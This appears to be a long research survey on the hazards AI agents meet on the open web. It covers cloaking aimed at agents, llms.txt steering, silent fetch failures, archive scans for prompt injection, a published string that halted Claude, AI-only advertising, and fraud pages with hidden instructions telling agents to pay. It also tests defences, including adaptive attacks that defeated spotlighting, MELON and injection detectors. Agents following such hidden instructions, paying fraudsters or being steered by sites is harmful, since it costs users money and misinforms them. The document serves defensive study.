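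Only four sites served text addressed to AI systems without also sending it to browsers. Two published documentation for programming agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and one, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text. Of 77 sites whose pages contained phrases typical of text written for models, 76 sent the same phrases to browsers, so scanning a single copy of each page would find nearly all such text.

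Some sites also offer a plain-text Markdown version of a page, which any client can request. In 19 cases, this version contained notes to AI systems while the browser version had none. Most of these notes were harmless pointers, but two documentation sites told the agent to believe the page over its training, and one company told AI assistants how to describe the company.

The figure of four sites is not a count of deceptive sites, because the researchers inspected text by hand only if it mentioned AI or looked sponsored or instructive. A decoy page listing no open recalls would meet none of these criteria, so it would be counted as altered content without anyone checking whether it was true.

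A supplier who only deleted the recall banner might not be counted. Suppose a 600-word page has a 20-word banner at the top. Assuming none repeats, the page has 596 five-word sequences with the banner and 576 without it. The dissimilarity is 20 ÷ 596, or about 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05. The second measure would also miss the deletion, because it counts only added words. In the team's test with planted changes, the method detected just 42% of the smallest deletions, which removed a tenth of the text.

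The method also misses cloaking aimed only at verified fetchers, except on the few pages where the team used Anthropic's fetcher. It doesn't detect changes to images. The team skipped search, login and shopping-cart pages. They checked at most three pages per site, so they would probably never have opened the supplier's recall notice. A site that alters its content only after tracking a visitor's behavior would have returned its normal pages to these single requests.

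### How the differences change an agent's answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether these differences matter to users by giving six open models the agent's copy and the browser's copy of 331 altered pages and 38 refused ones. Each model wrote a short summary and answered a question about what the site offered. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. As a control, the models also answered from two browser copies of the same page, and up to a quarter of those answers differed materially.

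Material changes were more common than in the control by 83 to 100 percentage points on refused pages, 61 to 78 points on pages with text removed, and 31 to 60 points on pages with text replaced. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of the comparisons.

When a site refuses a page to an agent, the agent may honestly tell its user "the site blocked me". That is materially different information from a summary of the page, and the test counts it in the same way as an invented summary. The result for refused pages therefore shows that users lose the content, but not that agents deceive them about it.

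The result for shortened pages is more troubling because the agent has no error to report. It could notice that a page seems thin, but the study didn't record how often this happened. The models were also fairly weak (Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025). They answered from a single page, while a current commercial agent would often consult a second source.

### Openly published instructions in llms.txt

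Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models and lists its main pages. The convention dates from 2024, and agents don't have to read the file. Of the 6,648 popular domains that returned a page to Chrome, 17% had an llms.txt file. On about 70 sites, the file also included instructions for the model on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer over those on other sites, or which products to recommend.

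The team collected 66 of these directives and wrote 118 questions whose answers they might affect. The six models answered each question from the site's homepage and the file, once with the directive and once without it. A judge that didn't know which version the model had seen decided whether the answer followed the directive.

| System prompt | Directive removed | Directive kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
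| Ordinary | 50.0% | 56.9% | 6.9 points |
| Warns that retrieved text is untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | 6.7 points |

*Answers that followed the site's directive, averaged over six models.*

Half of the answers agreed with the directive even when the model never saw it, presumably because a company's homepage already describes the company the way it wants. Seeing the directive changed about one answer in fifteen. When the system prompt warned about retrieved text, models were slightly less likely to repeat the site's preferred message with or without the directive, but the directive's effect was almost the same.

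An effect of this size matters only if agents open the file. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the files received no requests. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of web pages, searched 584,107 llms.txt files for phrases typical of steering or prompt injection. It found mild steering, such as advice to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files, promotional orders, such as never to mention competitors, in 102, and genuine prompt injections in only four. All four appeared to be jokes or deliberate tests. The search would have missed unusual wording, but it found no sign that attackers have taken much interest in llms.txt.

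### Successful fetches that return no content

Many fetches fail even when the visitor looks like an ordinary browser, and Zhang measured how often they fail silently. Over three days in October 2026, two programs, one making static fetches and the other rendered ones, visited popular and less popular sites, pages linked from llms.txt files, and 4,795 addresses that AI systems had cited as sources. Both programs identified themselves as Chrome, so they avoided the penalty for declaring an AI agent.

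The static program requested 7,293 pages and got a 200 response for 60.2% of them. A language model then sorted the successful responses by content.

| What arrived | Example | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | An article or a product listing | 3,575 |
| Page frame without its content | A product grid that reads "Loading" | 354 |
| Error page or a different page | The homepage in place of an article | 341 |
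| Challenge | A test to show that the visitor is human | 159 |
| Block page | A notice that the site doesn't serve this location | 83 |
| Parked domain or placeholder | A hosting company's default page | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of an article | 21 |

*All 4,560 static responses with a 200 status, including some from made-up addresses.*

Zhang also counted a page as unusable if the static fetch returned less than half of the sentences and figures in the rendered version. By this standard, 20.9% of the pages that returned a 200 status lacked their main content. The share was lowest, at 9.8%, for pages linked from llms.txt files, partly because the sample favoured links known to work. It was 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites and 23.2% for the cited sources.

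The labelling model was somewhat too strict. When a second model reviewed a sample of its labels, the estimate for one part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. The true overall figure may therefore be below 20.9%, but it is still high enough that a 200 status is weak evidence that an agent has read the page.

Some sites also return a 200 (success) status for pages that don't exist. When Zhang requested a random, made-up address, 13.1% of the sites that replied reported success. Similarly, when Common Crawl requested llms.txt files, 40% of the successful replies were ordinary web pages instead of text files. If a supplier deletes an old recall notice, an agent that follows a link to it may receive the homepage with a 200 status, find no mention of the recall, and conclude that there isn't one.

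A rendered fetch avoids some of these failures but causes others. The static fetch was unusable for 11.4% of the pages whose rendered version had its main content. The rendered fetch failed for 6.5% of the pages that the static fetch retrieved properly, sometimes because the site blocked the automated browser. Rendering was also about twelve times slower, with a median of 19.7 seconds compared with 1.6 seconds for the static fetch.

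### Mistaking a failed fetch for a changed source

These failures can corrupt research about AI as well as an agent's answers. Zhang took 6,156 pairs of claims and cited sources from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers that experts had checked in 2023. A model compared each claim with the live version of its source in 2026. If the source had supported the claim in 2023 but no longer did, it had apparently drifted, meaning that its content had changed at the same address.

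When Zhang treated every HTTP 200 response as the real page, 21.9% of the sources that had supported their claims appeared to have drifted. The figure fell to 5.8% after Zhang excluded unusable responses. Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 were failed fetches: 96 error pages, substitutes or parked domains; 73 blocks or challenges; and 48 empty or partial pages.

The model that judged the claims may have made mistakes, so neither percentage is exact. Even so, the gap between them means that trying to detect cloaking by simply comparing old and new copies of a page would produce about four false signs of change for every real one.

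### Simple checks for unusable pages

An agent's developer can catch most of these failures without another language model. Zhang's best simple detector flags a reply if it meets any of three conditions:

- The page has fewer than 930 characters of text.
- A link to a page deep in the site led to the homepage instead.
- The text resembles what the same site returns for a made-up address.

Together, these checks found 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. The 86% includes replies from made-up addresses, which the third check is designed to catch. On real pages alone, the checks found 79% of the unusable responses.

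More sophisticated detectors gave little benefit. A trained text classifier found 91% of the bad pages but raised false alarms on 13.3% of good ones. Qwen3-32B, a general language model asked to classify each page, found only 57%. It misclassified two thirds of the empty page frames as real content, which helps explain how an agent can read such a page and continue without noticing a problem.

Software can use a flag to decide when to try a slower, rendered fetch. In a simulation, rendering only the flagged pages obtained usable content for 81.4% of pages, slightly more than rendering every page, and took an average of 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6. Unusable pages that the agent would have read without warning fell from 25.7% to 7.8%.

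Zhang built these checks to catch accidents, so a decoy of normal length at the correct address would pass them. A genuine page containing little more than "no open recalls" would be short enough to be flagged. This false alarm is tolerable, since a second fetch would return the same sentence and the agent could then report it with a little more confidence.

### Whether reliable sites shut agents out more often

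Refusals do more damage if they come mainly from good sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades the accuracy of news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. On average, the reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers and the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

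The gap grew quickly between September 2023 and May 2025. The share of reputable sites that excluded an AI crawler more than doubled from 23%, while the share of other sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

But robots.txt records only what sites ask crawlers to do. The team also requested homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which sites refused them, and the two groups looked much more alike in this test.

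| Measure | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt excludes at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Site refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Site refuses Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

Sites that publish misinformation may use the same CDNs with the same default settings. The requests imitated those of the real crawlers but were unverified, so the figures probably overstate how often either group blocks the real crawlers.

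The effect on an agent depends on whether its fetcher obeys robots.txt. In May 2025, about 45% of reputable sites disallowed ChatGPT-User in robots.txt, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. If a search returned eight pages from reputable sites and two from misinformation sites, a fetcher that obeyed these rules would be left, on average, with 4.4 reputable pages and at least 1.9 misinformation pages, raising the misinformation share from 20% to about 30%. A fetcher that ignored robots.txt and was blocked at the same rates as ClaudeBot would lose about a quarter of each group, leaving the share at 20%. OpenAI has said that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so the second case may be closer to what its users get.

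Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues focus more on training data and make no claim about how models behave as a result. But there is some evidence from how often chatbots cite the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, also found that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's news answers, while Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of queries and Perplexity for 36%.

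Without access to the BBC, most of the models reached their correct answers through secondary sources. However, several articles that seem to agree may all repeat one BBC report that the agent could not open.

Publishers are also becoming more selective about which AI companies' bots they allow. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, now excludes every bot that isn't on an approved list. The list has more than 60 entries, including three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company. So far, about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers exclude bots by default. If more of them do, two agents that obey robots.txt could answer the same question from different evidence because their developers have different licensing deals.

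Companies that want customers have an incentive to let agents read their websites. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), only five of 569 startup websites used robots.txt to exclude a fetcher that acts on a user's request. Most startups use their pages to sell something else, but news publishers sell the pages themselves, so they have more reason to keep agents out. The purchasing agent may therefore be able to read the supplier's product page but not the trade magazine's report of the recall.

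## Scans and case reports of attacks on the open web

Chen and colleagues requested each page eighteen times, which limited them to a few thousand sites. To search more of the web for text aimed at AI readers, researchers use archives such as Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Scanning an archive can show that such text exists and where it sits on a page, and the wording often reveals what its writer wanted.

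The archive contains only the copy each site sent to Common Crawl's crawler. If a supplier sends a decoy to ChatGPT and Claude and the true recall notice to everyone else, the archive will hold the true notice. The scans also search for characteristic phrases, so they would miss a decoy that merely lists no open recalls. And an archived page doesn't show which agents read it or what they did next.

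### How much text the scans found

In April 2026, Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google published *AI threats in the wild*, based on several Common Crawl snapshots. A program first searched for common prompt-injection phrases, such as commands to disregard a model's instructions. The Gemini model then assessed whether each phrase fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. The filtering was necessary because most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

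Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no total, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the matches, some in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. These pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (named web servers) in the sample.

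The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team searched these services only for pages that matched a phrase.

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and half of the hosts carried the same instruction, which told the AI to repeat a fixed text indefinitely. The practice was rare on the crawled web, although Khodayari and colleagues call it widespread. They describe their count as a lower bound because their phrase list would miss disguised or non-English text and the archive omits most pages behind a login.

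The third scan covered only HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined the headers of 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, and 7,271 of them just pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

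Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the headers of more than 1,600 hosts, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ mainly because of where they looked, since 1,700 of their 2,042 hosts came from Censys. An agent that follows links and search results is more likely to reach the pages in Common Crawl than an obscure server that only an address scan would find.

Andrews counted 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These sites may use the label only for traffic statistics, but classifying visitors is also the first step in cloaking.

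### What the writers seem to want

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by apparent purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI reader, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI visitors, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
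| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret information | 13 | 10 |

*Some injections have more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.*

The study's classification of disruption as offensive is doubtful, because site operators placed about 80% of all the injections themselves. An owner who tells scrapers to output random numbers may only want to spoil the stolen copy. Google likewise found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, along with some promotion and some attempts to keep AI systems away. One site contained text meant to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text, which could stop an agent from finishing its task.

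The promotional injections come closest to what a dishonest supplier would want, but more than a third of them came from a single host, whose 540 pages carried instructions for AI readers to trust no other source on the pages' subject. Only 1.4% of the injections were in users' comments, where the fake reviewer in the recall example could plant one. The true share may be larger, since Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

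Serious attacks were rare. Google saw a small number of attempts to steal data, and the one it describes was a site owner's experiment. It also found several sites with commands that would delete the files on a user's machine, but thought them unlikely to work. None of these attempts resembled the more sophisticated attacks that security researchers had published.

In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, about 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, code comments and structured data written for search engines. The study's headline figure of 87% for hidden text also includes text that the page's styling conceals. But its test for concealment was broad. It counted faint text that many people can read, and text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a reader may be able to scroll to.

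Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The figure covers only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it doesn't show how quickly owners usually remove injections.

### Whether the text works on a model

A scan of archived web pages cannot show that an agent obeyed instructions in them. Google's study described only attempts that would manipulate an AI system "if successful", but AI News (2026) reported it under the claim that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents.

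Khodayari and colleagues also tested real injections on models. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each with a distinct injection, in four formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. With plain text the rate was 3.9%, and for the small models it reached 8.0%. With the page's full code it was 1.1%, perhaps because the code shows that the text is hidden.

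The rate among instructions that reached the model is probably higher, since text in a header disappears when software reduces a page to plain text. About a fifth of the runs that used a page's full code failed with an error because the page was too long for the model's context. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then complied with it.

Andrews ran a smaller test in October 2026 with three Claude models in Claude Code. The models detected instructions in the test headers and by default did not act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the header instructions in 7 of 9 runs. A buyer who tells a purchasing agent to "follow the supplier's ordering instructions" may likewise lead it to follow instructions in the supplier's headers.

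### A test string that stopped Claude

The best-documented case of retrieval suppression on the open web involves a string from Anthropic's documentation. Claude's safety filters can halt a reply partway through, and Anthropic published the string so that developers could test how their software handles this. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into Claude's context could stop the model without persuading it of anything.

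The effect could also persist. Many applications save a conversation and resend all of it to the model at each turn, so if the saved text contained the string, every later turn also stopped until somebody removed the string.

Some site owners used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the blog. People who asked Claude about the blog would get a notice that safety filters had paused the chat. The string worked only with particular formatting. It also didn't work immediately, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one.

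This was harsher than a 403, because the string ended the whole conversation, including any work unrelated to the blog.

In March 2026, an AI agent called Tom, which runs on Claude, wrote in its blog post *The Refusal String Attack* that someone had put the string on its Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Each time a scheduled run fetched the page, the fetch succeeded, but the model stopped before it could use the page or do anything else, and the run ended.

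Finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs listed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong, so Tom's operator removed the Wikipedia task. The runs kept failing. This fits Frichette's explanation of persistence, because earlier runs had left the string in Tom's saved context. The operator cleared that context and changed the software to replace the string before it reaches the model.

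The story relies on the agent's own account. Frichette's description of the mechanism makes the story plausible but doesn't confirm that anybody posted the comment. Wikipedia's public edit history would be better evidence than the post.

Tom wrote that the session returned no error. According to Frichette, Anthropic's API marked such replies as refusals, but without an explanation. The software around the model therefore received a refusal signal, and the failure was silent because the software didn't pass that signal on in a form the operator could understand.

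Forcing the agent to stop would not have helped the supplier sell a recalled brake part, because a stopped agent places no order. It would have worked better against a monitor. If the lift company ran a nightly check that sent a message only when it found a new recall, a run that stopped on the supplier's page would send no message, just like a run that found no new recalls.

Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. In the September crawl, Andrews still found two sites sending strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, in headers with anti-AI names. An attacker could still try to set off a model's safety filters with text that actually breaks the rules, but would no longer have a published string that works every time.

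### Advertisements that only AI readers receive

On 28 July 2026, *TIME* magazine began putting advertisements into a version of its pages that it sends only to AI agents. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that the magazine had already been converting its pages to plain Markdown text for AI readers. The advertising company Mobian supplies the advertisements, which are written as questions and answers about the brand and labelled "sponsored content".

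Two developers then tested what the site sends. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, fetched one article repeatedly, changing only the name the client declared. Requests declared as Chrome received a page of 303,235 bytes, and those declared as ClaudeBot received 13,409 bytes of plain text. That article had no advertisement. But a list of the year's best inventions, fetched as ClaudeBot, included a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, and the version for people didn't mention the bank.

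Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages fetched under AI names. The advertisements came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the page by size.

| Declared name | Schmalbach's result | Lane's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Normal page | Normal page |
| Googlebot | Normal page | Normal page |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot, OAI-SearchBot | AI version | AI version |
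| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Refused | AI version |
| Common Crawl's crawler | – | Refused |

*What* TIME *sent to each name in August 2026. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search.*

Lane at first saw the same refusals as Schmalbach and theorised that *TIME* was blocking OpenAI's training crawler and its live fetcher. Lane then sent the same crawler names from a different program and received the AI version, which disproved the theory. The site had apparently detected that the first program was a script posing as GPTBot. Schmalbach's refusals may have the same cause.

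Lane's requests under the name of Common Crawl's crawler were still refused after Lane switched programs. If the site also refuses the real crawler, scans of the Common Crawl archive will miss the clearest public case of a site sending content only to AI readers. Chen and colleagues probably did find this case, since they report a major news publisher that inserted a bank's sponsored text.

*TIME*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, has openly explained the product in several interviews. He told Marketing Brew, in *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, that the aim is to get "those brand facts into that knowledge layer of the AI". He believes that AI companies store the pages their agents read, because *TIME* has counted more visits from AI services than citations for some articles. Another possible explanation is that *TIME* missed some citations.

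Perplexity, which has a licensing deal with *TIME*, called the advertisements deceptive. Howard replies in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) that they are "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. *TIME* showed Perplexity the AI version and the ordinary page side by side and has not changed its position. Howard adds that Perplexity's crawlers have not slowed down.

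The practice is plainly cloaking. Lane suspects that Googlebot gets the normal page because Google has long punished sites for cloaking. The content is also plainly advertising, which somebody paid for and the publisher labelled. It is not context poisoning, because it contains no known falsehood and no instructions for the model.

Whether the advertisement misleads users depends on whether its label reaches them. If an assistant recommends Ally Bank and adds that the information came from a paid advertisement in *TIME*, the user can discount the recommendation as any magazine reader would. But many systems split a page into short passages before they store it, and Lane points out that a passage from the middle of the advertisement would carry *TIME*'s name and no label. The user would then see the bank's own claims attributed to *TIME*, and would not find those claims on the page.

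Neither developer asked an assistant about banks afterwards, so their tests don't show whether the advertisements changed any answers. Digiday reports that it is unclear whether models treat such text differently from journalism. The advertiser's interests also conflict with the publisher's defence. As The Media Copilot's interviewer suggested to Howard, a model that reads the label correctly may well ignore the advertisement, so the advertisement could be worth most when the label gets lost.

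Other sites can already do the same without *TIME*'s disclosures. *aiMiles*, a plugin for the website software WordPress, checks each visitor's declared name against those of more than 25 known AI bots. When it finds a match, an outside service adds a sponsored message to the page and sends the altered page to the bot, while people get the original. A trade magazine with such a plugin could sell the brake supplier a few sentences praising the supplier's safety record, and the buyer's agent would read them alongside an honest article about brakes.

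### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two sets of live websites that tried to use agents for fraud. The first was fake documentation for software that programmers might want to install. The site had filled its pages with search terms to rank highly. Hidden text told AI agents that an error would go away once they bought a $3 licence key, by card or by sending cryptocurrency. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency received a worthless key. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site.

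The second site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. The instructions included no request for payment, but anyone who followed an assistant's link to the site would have landed on a fraudster's page.

Zscaler tested both sites on agents running 26 models. For the payment site, the agents had a payment tool with no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. Agents running four of the models, none of them a current flagship, paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two models from Meta's Llama 3 series.

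Whether a model accepted the imitation DeBank site depended on what else it could read. No model accepted the imitation when it also had the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was the only page. Similarly, agents in the ClawSafety tests were hard to fool with wrong data when they had the right data in their files.

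These tests show that the pages existed and that some models would have paid, but not that any agent in use did pay. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier frauds. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent made it, because the site showed the same payment options to human programmers.

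Losses are still possible, since card payments would not appear in the wallet. In *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler director told SC Media that the sums may be deliberately small, to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts. Victims who lost $3 might never notice, and few would report it.

Some accounts report the attempts as actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) more carefully attributes the results to Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. Zscaler itself obscures this distinction by describing the results as "measurable real-world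 impact". Better evidence would be a payment record matched to an agent's log, showing that the agent read the page and then sent the money.

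## Tests of defences

To protect an agent, a developer can have it prove its identity when it requests a page, compare the page with a second copy, or filter the text before the model reads it. The developer can also limit what the text can make the agent do, or have the agent consult another source or a person before it acts. Most of these measures help against only some of the three attacks, because an attacker may withhold content, replace it or add to it.

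### Signing the agent's requests

Sites refuse many agents because they can't verify the names the agents give. A large AI company can publish its network addresses, but a small developer often rents addresses from a cloud provider. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a signature that any operator could use. The proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, is a draft internet standard and may still change. It works like this:

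1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the site's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers, which carry the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
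4. The site, or its CDN, gets the public key from that address or from a saved copy and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that operator, such as letting the agent in or limiting its requests.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the text, but not that the operator is honest. Anyone who copies a signature that covers only the domain can reuse it for any page on the site until it expires. The draft therefore recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and an agent can also sign the path of the page it wants. A site can answer an unsigned request with a 403 and ask for a signature, so an agent could recover from some refusals by signing and retrying.

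The evidence that signatures would reduce mistaken refusals is indirect. Anthropic's fetcher got past most refusals by connecting from a published address, but Chen and colleagues did not test signatures. They argue that signatures would let operators without their own addresses prove who they are.

Signing has a disadvantage, because a hostile site also learns who is reading. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and their list of uses includes "Providing different content to bots". That can be harmless, as when a site sends a plain-text version. A dishonest supplier can already use the User-Agent to decide who gets a decoy, but a researcher who gives the same name will also receive the decoy and can expose it. With signatures, the supplier could send the decoy only to the real agent, and then only the agent's operator could catch it. Published addresses already create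 this risk for the large companies.

The signature covers only the request, not the page that comes back, so it can help an agent get past a mistaken refusal but can't help it detect a decoy or a false review.

### Fetching the page twice

An agent can look for a decoy by fetching the page again as an ordinary browser, preferably from another network. Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines do this and flag any text that appears only in the copy sent to the agent. This check would catch *TIME*'s advertisements but not a deleted recall banner, so the agent must also flag text that appears only in the browser's copy.

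The full measurement took eighteen requests and about a minute per page, which is too slow for a user who is waiting. Comparing the agent's copy with a single browser copy would be faster, but it wouldn't show how much the page changes by itself. With one browser copy and false alarms still held to about 1%, the method found 77% of planted changes, down from 97%. A second browser copy would recover most of that loss. It would add only a second or two for a static fetch, but about 20 seconds for a rendered one at the speeds Zhang measured.

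Most of the differences would probably be harmless, since most of those measured on popular sites had little to do with AI. An agent that warned its user about every difference would soon become annoying, so it would do better to check whether a difference affects the user's question, as a missing recall notice would.

A server can defeat the comparison by working out that the two requests are linked. Two visits to the same obscure page within a few seconds look suspicious even from different networks, and the supplier could send the decoy to both. If the guess is wrong, the supplier risks a real buyer noticing the decoy. A supplier could also change a lot of irrelevant text on every visit. This would increase the page's normal variation, and because the method ignores differences no larger than that, a missing banner would be harder to detect.

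The browser fetch also conflicts with honest self-identification, since it works only if the site doesn't recognise the agent, and it can get around a site's refusal to serve agents. An agent could avoid getting around refusals by identifying itself first and fetching the second copy only if the site had served the page, but the second request would still hide that it is an agent.

Zychlinski suggests that security services do the checking instead, by running crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor and bait agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to get data out of them. Zychlinski did not test either idea. Both would probably work better against a site that attacks every agent than against a supplier who falsifies one rarely visited page.

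### Marking fetched text as untrusted

Many developers put markers around fetched text and instruct the model to treat it as data, a method called spotlighting. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the fetched text to keep the model on task. Both require few resources and do well against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates as low as 1% for the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

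They then used a program to adapt the attacks. It had a language model write variations of an attack, tried them on the defended agent, and developed the most promising ones further. The success rate rose above 95% against both methods. Participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One attack beat sandwiching by presenting the harmful action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

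Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, some of them designed to stop users from misusing a model. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The success rate of attacks on a model specially trained to ignore instructions in data rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also got past four detectors that screen text for attacks, succeeding 71% of the time against the most resistant one and more than 90% against the other three.

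MELON, one of the twelve defences, resembles a second fetch in that it runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the fetched text probably caused it. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the second run. An attacker who knew about it could add separate directions for an agent that was only summarising, much as a cloaking server responds differently to a checker, and this raised the success rate to 95%.

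These attackers had plenty of computing power and detailed feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who posts a fake review gets no such feedback from the lift company's agent, though they could practise on the same product. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier. The results are a reason to be wary of low success rates measured with fixed attacks, but not a good estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

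Markers also did little against the mild steering in llms.txt files.

### Detectors trained on real injections

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study, led by a different Chen from the one who measured cloaking. The team, mostly from the AI search company Perplexity, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had visited over the previous year. The collection doesn't show how common injections are, because the team started from pages that a classifier or keyword search had already picked out.

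BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector trained on the pairs. Given the pages' HTML, it classified 98.3% of test pages correctly and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score among the general models, classified 91.1% correctly and flagged 14.3% of clean pages. The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. It did worse on plain Markdown text than on HTML, wrongly flagging 7.4% of clean pages.

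A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged the page but followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. These figures include some trivial lapses, because the grader counted even a small move towards the instruction, such as adopting a requested tone.

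The team also tested adaptive attacks. An automated attacker started each task with the original injection and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
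| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

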